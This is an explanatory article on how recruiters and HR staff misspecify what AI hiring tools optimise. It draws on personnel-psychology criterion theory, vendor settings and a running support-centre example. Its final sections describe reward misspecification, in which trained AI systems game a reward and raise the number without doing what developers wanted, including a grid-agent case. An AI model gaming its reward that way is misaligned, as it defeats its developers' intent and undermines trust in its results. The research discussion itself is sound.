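# When non-expert operators misspecify what an AI hiring tool should optimize

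## Who decides what an AI screening tool looks for

An AI screening tool is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants, usually from their résumés and application forms, before a person decides whom to hire. Vendors such as Workday, Greenhouse, Ashby and Eightfold usually supply it as part of an applicant tracking system, the database in which an employer keeps its vacancies and applications. The software comes with no description of any particular job, so a recruiter, HR administrator or hiring manager at the employer has to supply one. This person, the operator, typically knows the job well but has no training in measurement or machine learning. The tool applies whatever the operator enters to every applicant.

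The manager of a customer-support centre might want to hire agents who solve customers' problems. This is the goal, meaning what the employer wants from the people it hires, whether or not anyone has written it down. Résumés rarely show how well somebody solves problems, so the manager sets the tool to favour people who quickly close tickets, the records of individual customers' requests. Speed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. It makes some sense, since an agent who knows the product will often be quick. But agents can also be quick because they pick easy tickets or mark problems solved before customers have tried the fix. A tool's objective is what it in effect ranks applicants by once configured. Here the objective is evidence of speed, and the gap between that and the goal is a misspecification, meaning a gap that comes from how somebody set the tool up.

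### How many employers use these tools

SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. It found that 39% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in their HR function, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. The HR figure was 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% in those with fewer than 100. Recruiting includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share that screens applicants with AI is probably below 27%. SHRM did not weight the answers, and its report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. The survey also found that 56% did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

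In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) use US Census Bureau survey data from November 2025 to January 2026 to estimate that 18% of firms use AI in at least one business function, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Hiring is not among the leading uses they list. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, a response rate they put at around 10%.

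Polls by companies that sell résumé services report far higher figures. Resume.org's figure for August 2025 was 57% of companies, according to HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*. MyPerfectResume (2026), in *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, reported 73% from a poll of 1,000 HR employees, and Resume Genius reported 87% from a poll of 1,500 hiring managers and members of hiring teams. The polls are hard to reconcile on automatic rejection. According to WICPA (2026), an accountants' institute that summarised the 73% poll, 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before any human review. In another Resume Genius poll, covered by CPA Practice Advisor in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review. The questions differed, but hardly enough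 to explain a tenfold gap.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, repeat an even larger figure, 90% of employers, but qualify it with "allegedly". They suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies screen with general-purpose large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), and add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics on this hard to get. The better evidence suggests that perhaps a quarter of organisations used AI somewhere in recruiting at the end of 2025. The share of applicants who encountered it was probably higher, because large employers use it more and receive more applications, but none of these surveys counts applicants.

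### One application, step by step

Suppose an applicant to the support centre has spent four years fixing technical faults that often took an hour each. The applicant submits a résumé and an application form, which may include knockout questions, used to reject applicants. *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions*, a help page from another vendor, Kula, describes how the software compares each answer with the operator's rule and rejects the people whose answers match it, with no manual review.

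Next, software turns the résumé into data such as job titles, employers, dates and skills. Workday derives one set of skills from the application and another from the job requisition, the employer's internal record of the vacancy, and calculates how similar they are. Omissions matter at this stage. The applicant's résumé has no ticket-closing rate, for example, because the old employer never counted tickets. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, argues that a system should treat a missing fact as unknown rather than silently count it against the applicant.

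The tool then scores applicants, in a form that varies by vendor. Eightfold gives each a match score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Greenhouse sorts people into strong, good, partial and limited matches, and puts résumés that need manual review in a separate group. In Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, a language model marks each of the operator's criteria as met, not met or undecided, and the recruiter can sort applicants by the percentage met.

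A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Sometimes the operator sets it as a number or a rule. Often it is informal, and the recruiter starts at the top of the list and stops when there are enough people to interview. Ashby and Greenhouse both let recruiters act on many applicants at once. Employment Hero sells an agent that automatically moves qualified applicants to the next stage and leaves the clearly unqualified ones for a person to review.

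Recruiters review applicants after the tool has scored them. Greenhouse describes its product as assistive, says that recruiters remain responsible for every decision, and lets them override a score. But the experienced fault-fixer in the support-centre example may still be in the "limited" group, below two hundred people who look faster, and an override helps only if a recruiter opens the résumé. Zhao and Wei point out that errors at an early stage of such pipelines limit what later stages can recover.

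### What the vendor fixes and what the operator sets

Vendors set the model or matching algorithm, how the software extracts skills, the scale of the score, and the settings available to operators. They also set the safeguards. Greenhouse blocks operators from adding a protected attribute such as gender and warns them when a skill could stand in for one. Ashby's "Validate" button checks whether a criterion is clear and objective and whether it might breach equal-opportunity rules. Operators can still use a flagged criterion, though Ashby advises against it.

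None of these checks tests whether the criterion has anything to do with good work. "Has closed at least 50 support tickets a day" is clear and easy to verify, and would very likely pass. Ashby's advice on writing criteria recommends measurable requirements that a résumé can prove, and suggests replacing "has good taste" with "has led design for consumer SaaS products" (software sold by subscription). This is sound advice for getting consistent answers from a language model, but following it means replacing the goal with a proxy. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* tells employers to write their own policy on approved criteria and weights.

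*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) divides what an employer configures into three parts: job requirements, screening rules that determine how an assessment affects a candidate's progress, and permissions to change those rules or grant exceptions. Commercial products split the first two into a longer list of settings. Ticket speed could enter the support centre's tool through any of these settings.

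| Setting | What the operator supplies | How ticket speed could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | Text that the tool mines for skills | "Fast-paced, high-volume environment" |
| Required and preferred qualifications | Skills, job titles, years of experience | "High-volume queue experience", marked as required |
| Rejection questions | Form questions with a disqualifying answer | "Have you handled 50 tickets a day?" |
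| Weights | The importance of each item | Speed 60, fault-finding 40 |
| Cut-off | The score below which nobody reads on | 78 points out of 100 |
| Examples of good employees | Profiles for the tool to match | The three agents with the most closed tickets |
| Written instructions | A prompt for a language model | "Prefer applicants who resolve tickets quickly" |

Weights express value judgments, although they look technical. The example in Workday's *Create Candidate Rating Template*, a page of its administrator guide, gives the applicant's city a weight of 60 and the degree a weight of 40. Someone in Atlanta with a bachelor's degree gets 60 + 32 = 92 points. By the same arithmetic, someone in Dublin with a doctorate gets 48 + 40 = 88 and ranks lower. Workday means only to show how the form works, but an operator could save those numbers for a real vacancy. In the support centre, with speed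 weighted at 60 and fault-finding at 40, an applicant who scores 100 for speed and 50 for fault-finding ends with 80. A second applicant, who scores 60 for speed and 100 for fault-finding, ends with 76 and is hidden by a cut-off of 78. If the weights were swapped, the second applicant would lead by 84 to 70.

The operator's choice between "And" and "Or" also affects who is rejected. According to Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications*, joining two rejection questions with "And" rejects applicants who answer "No" to both, while "Or" rejects those who answer "No" to either.

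Examples of good employees deserve particular care. *Calibration & Filters Best Practices*, by Eightfold's community manager (dkreiger, 2024), advises operators to choose three to five "ideal candidates", often current employees, and says that these affect the match score more than anything else. The guide also describes a case similar to the support centre. A recruiter looking for a technical support analyst lists SQL (a database language), troubleshooting, computer science and customer service. Eightfold's software relates customer service mostly to retail skills, so listing it can bring in people who fit the technical job badly. The guide leaves the recruiter to decide whether to keep the skill, but warns that if it stays in, the system will learn the relationship as valid and strengthen it over time.

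### Tools trained on outcomes and tools that follow requirements

Personnel psychologists distinguish predictors from criteria, but vendors' manuals use the word "criteria" for both. A predictor is information an employer uses before hiring to forecast later work, such as a résumé score. A criterion is a measure of that work, such as a supervisor's rating. Screening tools differ in which of these the operator has to choose.

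An outcome-trained tool learns from past cases. Its developers take records of earlier applicants or employees, attach to each one a result, and fit a model that predicts the result from the résumé. For such a tool the operator picks the criterion. If the support-centre manager hands over each agent's tickets closed per shift, the misspecification enters there, and the model carries it into every pattern it learns. The model may forecast closing speed very accurately, and a good accuracy figure would then reassure everyone about the wrong thing. (Psychologists call the part of the goal that a criterion leaves out criterion deficiency, and the irrelevant part that gets in criterion contamination.)

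Sometimes the developer has already chosen the outcome the tool predicts, and that outcome may not measure job performance. Zhao and Wei describe recruitment platforms that learned from clicks, applications, messages and hires. Clicks are plentiful but weak evidence, while hires are few and arrive late. A missing application is also ambiguous, because the person may never have seen the job, may not have wanted it, may have expected to be rejected, or may have been unsuited to it. A model trained on these records predicts behaviour in the recruitment market, and its predictions have yet to be shown to relate to job performance.

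A requirement-following tool, such as Greenhouse's weighted skills or Ashby's prompts, compares applicants with a written description. The operator picks the predictors directly and may never name the outcome they are meant to predict. The operator can therefore misspecify the goal by choosing the wrong requirements or weights. Each choice rests on an unstated forecast, such as "people who have closed many tickets will serve our customers well". Because nobody has to write that forecast down, there is no later result to compare it with. Workday gives an example in its guide to HiredScore, a product that grades applicants from A to D by how well their résumés match the job description. A posting asks for a master's degree and ten years of experience, but the recruiter finds that a grade C applicant, with a bachelor's degree and eight years of more relevant experience, is the better fit. The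 grade correctly reflected how well the applicant matched the posting, but the posting's requirements were a poor guide to who would suit the job.

Some products combine the two. Eightfold's matching model is built with machine learning but also takes as inputs the skills, titles and ideal candidates that the employer specifies. An operator who picks three star agents as examples is supplying something like outcome data. The criterion is whatever made those three seem like stars, and it is left unstated.

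Both kinds of tool should be judged on validity, which is how far evidence supports using a score for a stated purpose. Validity therefore depends on the use. A score that predicts well how quickly someone closes tickets could be valid for staffing a queue of password resets but have little validity for finding people who can diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

### Whose error it is

In the support centre, the software works as the vendor describes, the model ranks applicants as instructed, and the manager means well. Other failures can produce an equally bad shortlist but need different remedies.

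A vendor's defect is a fault in the product, such as a parser that drops the second page of a résumé. It can be hard to separate from operator error. According to dkreiger, Eightfold's software does not generate error messages, so users should recheck the formatting of a skill if their pool suddenly falls from, for example, 12,000 people to 600. The operator made the typing mistake, but the vendor chose to design software that doesn't flag it.

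An error is the model's when the settings are right but the model misjudges the applicant. Roy and colleagues tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. When they removed three required qualifications from a résumé and asked the models to check for each one, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The score out of 100 that best separated the résumés a model would shortlist from those it would reject also varied, from 53 for one model to 73 for two others. If the vendor changes the model while the operator keeps a cut-off of 60, the screening rule effectively changes.

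These tests cannot catch an operator's error in the job description. Roy and colleagues, like Castleman and colleagues before them, build pairs of résumés from a job description and count a model as correct when it picks the applicant who meets more of its requirements. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked that applicant in 96% of pairs. If the job description listed ticket speed as the requirement, a model could score 100% and still send the support centre the wrong people every time.

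Deliberate discrimination differs from misspecification in intent. An operator who filters by graduation year to keep out older applicants has a tool that ranks as intended, and the wrong is in the operator's aim. Another operator might set the same filter because they sincerely believe recent graduates know newer software. No one could tell the two apart from the settings alone. The law may hold either employer responsible, or possibly the vendor, as the plaintiffs argue in the American case Mobley v. Workday.

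Responsibility gets harder to assign as vendors automate the set-up. Ashby generates suggested criteria from the job posting. Greenhouse has an assistant, still in beta, that drafts the weighted skills and filters from the operator's plain-language description of the role. It saves nothing until the operator reviews the draft and clicks "Apply setup". An operator who accepts a draft that overvalues speed has formally chosen that objective, but may never have considered speed a choice.

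## How personnel psychology describes a wrong target

Employers overvalued things like speed long before they had software for hiring. Personnel psychologists, who study how organisations select and assess workers, treat such mistakes as part of the criterion problem, the difficulty of knowing which of many possible measures of job performance is right. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, writes that the problem came to light through hundreds of studies, produced by the middle of the twentieth century, of how well selection tests predicted later performance. These showed that researchers had taken far more care over the tests than over the measures of performance. Gottfredson quotes the psychologist Wherry's verdict from 1957: "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully."

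### The ultimate criterion

Personnel psychologists call the right target the "ultimate criterion", a term from Robert Thorndike. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), Thorndike defined it in 1949 as everything an employer or trainer wants to achieve in the end by selecting or training people.

The idea of an ultimate criterion, the complete final goal of a job, came out of the wartime programme. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, suggests that the final goal for a bombardier might be to drop every bomb exactly on target in combat. But bombardiers also had to fire guns, and gunners had to help the crew identify targets, so he expected the complete goal to have several parts in most jobs. At the support centre, it would include fixing problems permanently, explaining the fixes to customers, and perhaps helping colleagues.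 The manager cannot determine from data whether helping colleagues belongs on the list. Thorndike held that people can settle an ultimate criterion only by reasoning about what they want, and he warned that this could be long and painful.

Employers can almost never measure the ultimate criterion, so they use substitutes. Thorndike called the earliest available ones immediate criteria, such as whether a trainee passed primary flight training, and later ones intermediate criteria. Even a superior's rating in a combat theatre counted as intermediate, because the aim was to find men who would fight well and the rating was only a substitute for that. Psychologists reached the combat theatres only late in the war and found patchy records, so they validated most of their tests against training results that nobody had compared with performance in combat.

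Thorndike wanted a substitute to be relevant, reliable and free from bias. Reliability means consistency. Low reliability weakens every correlation, but a larger sample can make up for that. Bias arises when assessors hold different groups to different standards, as when one flying school fails more trainees than another. Relevance matters most, and a larger sample does not improve it. Thorndike's example is a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school well but is useless for picking good combat gunners. Similarly, a support centre with a million ticket records could measure each agent's closing speed very precisely without knowing whether the agent had solved anything.

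### Relevance, deficiency and contamination

In *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor classified the ways a substitute measure can go wrong. The two main ones are easiest to see with two overlapping circles. Circle U is everything that makes up good performance in the job, and circle A is everything that affects the score on the actual measure. The overlap, U ∩ A, is the relevant part of the measure. The part of U outside A is criterion deficiency, and the part of A outside U is criterion contamination.

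Brown's *Evaluating Criterion*, a textbook chapter, applies the circles to an administrative assistant's job. Typing speed and punctuality fall in the overlap between the ultimate criterion and the actual criterion. The actual criterion omits written communication and creativity, and it is affected by how attractive and likeable the assistant is. Brown defines relevance as the percentage of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for, but calculating it requires scores for the ultimate criterion.

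The support-centre manager could choose among several criteria, all of them flawed:

| Criterion | Relevant part | Deficiency | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed per shift | Product knowledge, fluency with routine requests | Skill with unfamiliar faults, whether the fix lasts | Easy queues, tickets closed too early |
| Customer satisfaction score | Courtesy, clear explanations | Faults that return after the survey | Anger about prices or refunds |
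| Supervisor's rating | Teamwork, judgment in hard cases | Calls the supervisor never hears | Personal liking |
| Still employed after six months | Willingness to do the job | How well the agent does it | Pay at other local employers |

How much harm a flaw does depends on whether it is related to the information the tool uses. Suppose the night shift gets easier tickets. If the centre assigns shifts by lottery, this adds noise to the records but doesn't bias a model towards any kind of applicant, because nothing on a résumé predicts who will work nights. If the manager instead puts former shop workers on nights, the model will learn to favour retail experience. Deficiency works similarly. Technical certificates might predict skill with unfamiliar faults, but if the criterion leaves out such faults, the model won't learn that connection. It may even mark certificates down if the best diagnosticians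 get the slowest tickets. The National Research Council, following Brogden and Taylor, considers both flaws most serious when they are related to the predictors. Gottfredson adds that in practice it is difficult to know whether they are.

Brogden and Taylor's list has two more entries, according to SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the American society for industrial and organisational psychologists. One is scale unit bias, where equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in performance. An agent who goes from 20 tickets a day to 30 may have learned the product, while one who goes from 60 to 70 may have started skimping on each one. The other is criterion distortion, where the parts of a criterion are combined with the wrong weights.

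Wrong weights can also disadvantage a group of workers without anyone intending it. Gottfredson reasons that a criterion is biased against any group that on average has less of a skill it overweights or more of a skill it underweights. If agents who use screen readers take longer over each ticket, the centre will underrate them when it overvalues speed. On this argument, the most relevant criterion is also the least biased, and an employer can't find it simply by picking the measure with the smallest difference between groups.

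### From a résumé score to good work

Operators of requirement-following tools choose what to look for on a résumé, usually without choosing any measure of work. *Validity of Personnel Decisions* (Binning and Barrett, 1989) offers a way to connect the two by treating a hiring decision as a chain of inferences that links four things. The predictor measure is the score, and the predictor construct is the attribute it should reflect. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as conscientiousness. The performance domain is the set of work behaviours the employer values, and the criterion measure is the record that stands for them.

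| Inference | Question at the support centre | Evidence a screening tool usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor measure to predictor construct | Does "high-volume queue experience" on a résumé show that someone works fast? | Tests of whether the model finds the phrase |
| Predictor construct to performance domain | Do people who work fast solve customers' problems? | The operator's opinion |
| Predictor measure to criterion measure | Do applicants with high scores go on to close more tickets? | A correlation, if the employer kept records |
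| Criterion measure to performance domain | Do closed tickets reflect solved problems? | The opinion of whoever chose the criterion |
| Predictor measure to performance domain | Do applicants with high scores go on to solve more problems? | None directly |

The employer cares about the last row, but researchers can calculate a correlation only between the two measures and must argue for everything else. An employer can argue from the score to the performance domain through the criterion measure or through the construct. Either argument fails if one of its steps fails.

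An outcome-trained tool relies on the criterion measure. Its developers may show that high scorers close many tickets without testing whether closed tickets reflect solved problems. A requirement-following tool relies on the construct. The tests of language models by Roy and colleagues and by Castleman and colleagues cover only part of the link from résumé to construct. An operator who enters "high-volume queue experience" as a requirement also asserts that fast workers solve customers' problems, but doesn't have to provide evidence for this. The vendor may not have any either. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments, only one of which had published validation studies of its models.

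### Why one score for performance hides trade-offs

A support agent can be quick but rude, or patient but often wrong. Gottfredson lists eight distinctions an organisation may need to settle before it chooses a criterion. They include workers' best performance versus their usual performance, technical versus interpersonal skill, and average performance versus the share of work that falls below an acceptable standard. A support centre for payment terminals might care less about an agent's average call than about the one in fifty that leaves a shop unable to take payments.

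These distinctions affect which applicants a tool should favour. In *Procedures in employment psychology* (1926), Bingham and Freyd noted that a test may predict one kind of accomplishment but not another, and advised checking it against each criterion separately. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023), argue that a predictor works best when it measures the same thing as the criterion. They cite research on medical school admissions, where tests of interpersonal judgment predicted performance at schools focused on patient care but not at those focused on basic science. They also think this match between predictor and criterion helps explain why structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to every applicant, have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, against 0.19 for unstructured ones. Interviewers who plan their questions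 are more likely to ask about what the job requires.

The evidence is mixed. Hough and Oswald report a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which matching narrow mental abilities to job tasks made little difference to validity, perhaps because the measures of performance were too broad to show an effect. If so, a support centre that rates its agents only on overall performance could not tell whether its tool had found good diagnosticians.

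Averaging several criteria into one score loses the same information. Suppose the centre scores agents out of 100 for speed and for lasting fixes, then averages the two. An agent with 90 for speed and 50 for lasting fixes gets 70, and so does one with 55 and 85. A model trained on the average would treat them as equally good examples. Combining measures in different units can also weight them by accident. If agents close between 20 and 70 tickets a day and have customer ratings between 4.1 and 4.7, the sum of the two figures depends almost entirely on tickets. Bingham and Freyd warned investigators to adjust for this before averaging.

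An employer still has to weigh the dimensions against each other, since it either hires an applicant or doesn't. If it keeps the scores separate until that decision, somebody at least has to look at the trade-off and choose.

### Supervisors' ratings as criteria

Supervisors can judge things that nobody counts, such as whether an agent stays calm with an angry customer. Researchers use supervisors' ratings more than any other measure of job performance, although Bingham and Freyd's *Procedures in employment psychology* describes them as the least dependable criteria.

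One reason to doubt supervisors' ratings is that supervisors disagree with each other. Researchers measure this by interrater reliability, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same workers. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* gives the long-standing estimate as about 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimates 0.65 from 132 samples, with 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and 0.57 for managerial ones. On the usual interpretation, a reliability of 0.65 means about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings is error, which another supervisor's ratings would not reproduce.

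Two supervisors can agree on a rating and both be wrong, because they may share a prejudice or like the same person. According to SIOP's text, ratings are influenced by liking, by expectations about an employee's qualifications, and by whether the supervisor and employee have the same ethnicity. Supervisors are also prone to halo, which means they let a general impression affect how they judge each separate quality. A supervisor who thinks an agent is a star may rate the agent highly on fault-finding even if nobody has watched the agent do it. When halo is strong, a form with ten rating scales may provide little more information than a form with one.

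Researchers dispute how much of a performance rating reflects the worker. In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) argue that differences between the people being rated account for only about a quarter of the variance in ratings. They correct the usual correlations for this and conclude that selection tests predict performance better than those correlations suggest, because much of what the tests fail to predict has nothing to do with the worker. A reply, *Operational validity correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, rejects that correction. Either way, an employer that trains a model on one supervisor's ratings is partly training it to reproduce that supervisor's rating habits.

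Screening tools can also bias supervisors' later ratings. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions more highly. A supervisor who knows the software rated a new agent a "strong match" could do the same. The tool's scores would then correlate with later ratings even if the scores were unrelated to the agent's work.

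Ratings also change when pay or promotion depends on them, since supervisors and workers then have a reason to game the result. Gottfredson cites a finding that scores on the same performance measure are sometimes uncorrelated when one set is collected for research and the other for official appraisals.

Counting output avoids some of these faults but does not measure the same thing. Brown reports a meta-analysis in which objective and subjective measures of performance had a corrected correlation of only 0.389, so each would account for about 15% of the variance in the other. Bingham and Freyd thought output was by far the best criterion if it depended mainly on the worker's own ability and persistence. In a support centre, it also depends on which tickets each worker gets.

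### Whether anything can check a criterion

Researchers can check a predictor against a criterion, but Gottfredson argues that they generally have no empirical standard for checking the criterion itself. Any measure they used to do so would also need checking.

In Gottfredson's account, an organisation choosing a criterion begins with a goal, such as fewer repeat calls. It then forms a theory about which kind of performance would serve that goal, and finally finds or builds a measure of that performance. Researchers can establish, at least in part, what the measure captures. Gottfredson uses "relevance" to mean whether that kind of performance serves the goal, and she considers the criterion problem mainly one of relevance. In principle, one could test relevance by checking whether the measure predicts how well the organisation does. Without usable measures of organisational success, people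 have to rely on judgment and theory, and they often negotiate the answer.

Some criteria are still better than others. Gottfredson first asks what the criterion is for, then compares the possible criteria on validity, reliability, how easily their quality decays in use, cost, and whether the people involved accept them. Tickets closed per shift might be adequate for planning next month's rota but a poor basis for choosing whom to hire. Asking what the criterion is for helps only if the organisation knows the answer, and an operator filling in a form may never have discussed it with anyone.

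A manager can also check several imperfect measures against one another. Thorndike reasoned that when two substitutes correlate highly, evidence for one lends some support to the other, while a low correlation casts doubt on one or both, unless they measure different parts of the job. If agents who close many tickets also have few repeat calls, the manager has more reason to trust ticket counts. The check is weaker when the measures share a flaw. For instance, agents who get easy tickets would do better on both.

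Psychologists' most common advice is to start from a job analysis, a systematic study of a job's tasks and of what a worker needs to do them. Zhao and Wei say that it must come first and must define the criterion as well as the work. For an operator this would be a large improvement on copying last year's job posting. But Morgeson and Campion (2000), in *Accuracy in job analysis*, point out that job analysis has no gold standard either, because jobs change and are partly what people make of them. Building on Binning and Barrett, they identify three inferences that an analyst has to defend:

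- that the list of tasks represents the work people really do;
- that the list of skills and other attributes represents the capabilities behind good performance;
- that workers need those attributes to do those tasks.

Morgeson and Campion consider attributes harder to infer than tasks, and abilities harder than knowledge or skills. Most of an operator's settings are claims about attributes. They suggest matching each attribute to particular tasks in a grid, or asking people who know the job to rate how relevant it is. A manager could do that in an afternoon and might notice that "works fast" matches password resets but not fault-finding.

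Gottfredson worries about what a task list leaves out. Analysts often choose tasks by how frequent and how critical they are, and sometimes drop rare tasks before anyone has considered whether they are critical. At the support centre, this could exclude unfamiliar faults, where a good agent makes the most difference. A list of separate tasks also misses the work of juggling them. Gottfredson values a careful analysis as a source of hypotheses for later testing, not as proof that the criterion is right.

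### The comparison with reward misspecification

AI researchers call a similar problem reward misspecification. A developer trains a system to maximise a reward, a number meant to represent what the developer wants, and the system learns to raise the number without doing what the developer wanted.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the psychologists' concepts to prediction software, with hiring as one of its examples. An employer wants to know whether an applicant would succeed, but success is hard to measure, so evaluators often test the algorithm against past hiring decisions. An algorithm can predict those decisions accurately and still be wrong about who would succeed, just as Thorndike's vocabulary test could predict grades without finding good gunners. Castleman and colleagues make a similar criticism of résumé-screener evaluations, which typically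 use human ratings or past hiring decisions as the standard.

The comparison with reward fits tools trained on outcomes better than tools that follow stated requirements. In an outcome-trained tool, the criterion serves as the reward during training, and the more closely the model fits it, the more accurately the model reproduces whatever contaminates the criterion. Ashby's language model looks for evidence of speed because the operator tells it to, not because it was trained to find fast agents. A mistaken requirement is therefore closer to giving an employee the wrong instruction than to setting the wrong reward.

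A system trained by trial and error can discover a way of scoring points that its developer never imagined. A screening tool is also less likely to produce unexpected results because it can only reorder the people who applied. At the support centre, people find the unexpected ways to score well, such as the agents who pick easy tickets. A developer can often watch a system misbehave and correct the reward, but an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have worked.

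Psychologists' remedies work only if someone can say what a score measures. Hough and Oswald warn that AI hiring products risk "black-box empiricism", in which the data or the algorithm is too opaque to show which constructs it reflects. A manager who typed "resolves tickets quickly" can at least be asked why speed matters. If a model has instead learned its own pattern from the records of three star agents, the manager may be unable to say which attribute raises a candidate's score, let alone whether the job requires it.

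## How people turn a hiring goal into settings

People tend to reach a proxy for their goal in several small steps, each of which looks reasonable at the time. A manager who sets a screening tool to favour speed in handling tickets, for example, has probably never decided that speed is the support centre's goal. Some of the best-documented examples come from outside hiring, including one from a company that sold sales leads to car dealers.

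### How available data changes the target

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. The fieldwork included more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

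At first the staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the buyer's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the buyer. Dealers' past decisions were the obvious data for predicting this, but few dealers shared them because they had little to gain. CarCorp did have credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, but only as ranges, because American law prevented it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without the buyer's consent. Analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, and from then on the staff defined a good lead as a person whose score was above that threshold.

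| Step | CarCorp | A parallel at the support centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Better leads for dealers | Customers' problems solved |
| First proxy | Buyers whom a dealer would finance | Tickets marked as resolved |
| Second proxy | Dealers' past decisions | Tickets closed per shift |
| Third proxy | A credit score above 500 | "High-volume queue experience" on a résumé |

The last step changed who would lose out. If CarCorp had matched buyers to dealers, most buyers would have had some chance of reaching the dealer likeliest to finance them. With a threshold, it would send nobody with a credit score below 500 to any dealer, even if some dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas report that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of this choice. It depended on what data they had, what more data would cost and which kind of prediction looked feasible.

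The model never worked. Many leads had credit scores between 476 and 525, a range that included the threshold, and the models could separate them only slightly better than a coin toss. CarCorp halted the project. When an analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it was to tell one kind of poor credit score from another and said little about what made a lead good.

Passi and Barocas describe a single project, which they picked because the choice of target was easy to observe in it, though they saw similar things in others. The staff on that project could argue about the choice with colleagues, but an operator rushing to fill a vacancy may choose a proxy alone.

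The software can narrow the choice further. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) describes HR officers at a company that stored its applications in Oracle's Taleo, a hiring platform. They could sort candidates only by the fields Taleo offered, such as last name, and aimed to spend a minute on each candidate. They sometimes searched only part of the pool. If an officer sorts by last name and stops early, last name in effect becomes a hiring criterion, because candidates further down the list are never reviewed.

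### Whether experts do better

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people who knew reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward. Most were doctoral students, and all came from four American research universities. They had an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the agent to be hungry for as few of its 200 turns as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants set four rewards: for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. They also chose the learning algorithm, and could revise everything and try again.

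Giving one point for every turn without hunger and zero otherwise would have been correct, and any of the algorithms on offer could learn from that. Yet 97% of participants added rewards to guide the agent along the way, and 53% submitted rewards that failed to represent the task. Of the submissions, 83% worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and under those rewards the agent would score best by standing at the water and drinking forever.

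Participants usually made this mistake because they rated how good each situation seemed, without working out what an agent would do to collect the most points over time. Trial and error did not reliably correct the mistake, and it led many participants to tune their rewards to the particular set-up in front of them. Of 22 participants who tried several sets of rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a set that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

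In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and found a similar habit in 13, which rewarded hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as the outcome of the drive. A penalty for changing lanes, another such hint, would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes and leave out how to achieve them. Operators of requirement-following tools can't follow this advice, because a résumé contains no outcomes from a job the applicant hasn't started, so every requirement the operators enter is a hint about who might do well.

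The fact that experts fail at this doesn't necessarily mean untrained operators will fail more often. The experts' typical mistake concerned rewards that add up over many turns, whereas a screening tool usually scores an application once. The experts were also new to the grid. A manager who has spent years listening to support calls knows the job far better than they knew the grid, and may see immediately that a shortlist is wrong if it includes no one experienced at fixing faults.

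But the experts were told exactly what counted as success and could watch a trained agent within minutes. They each tried about four sets of rewards. An operator waits months for results and gets them only for the people hired. This makes mistakes harder to notice, even though the operator is better placed to know the goal.

The habit of judging each item separately probably does carry over. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Stone, who found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained an agent by giving it feedback. Someone who writes a prompt for a language model doesn't choose numerical rewards, but still has to foresee how several sensible sentences will together sort hundreds of résumés. None of these experiments recorded recruiters writing such prompts, so they can suggest which mistakes to look for but not how common those mistakes are.

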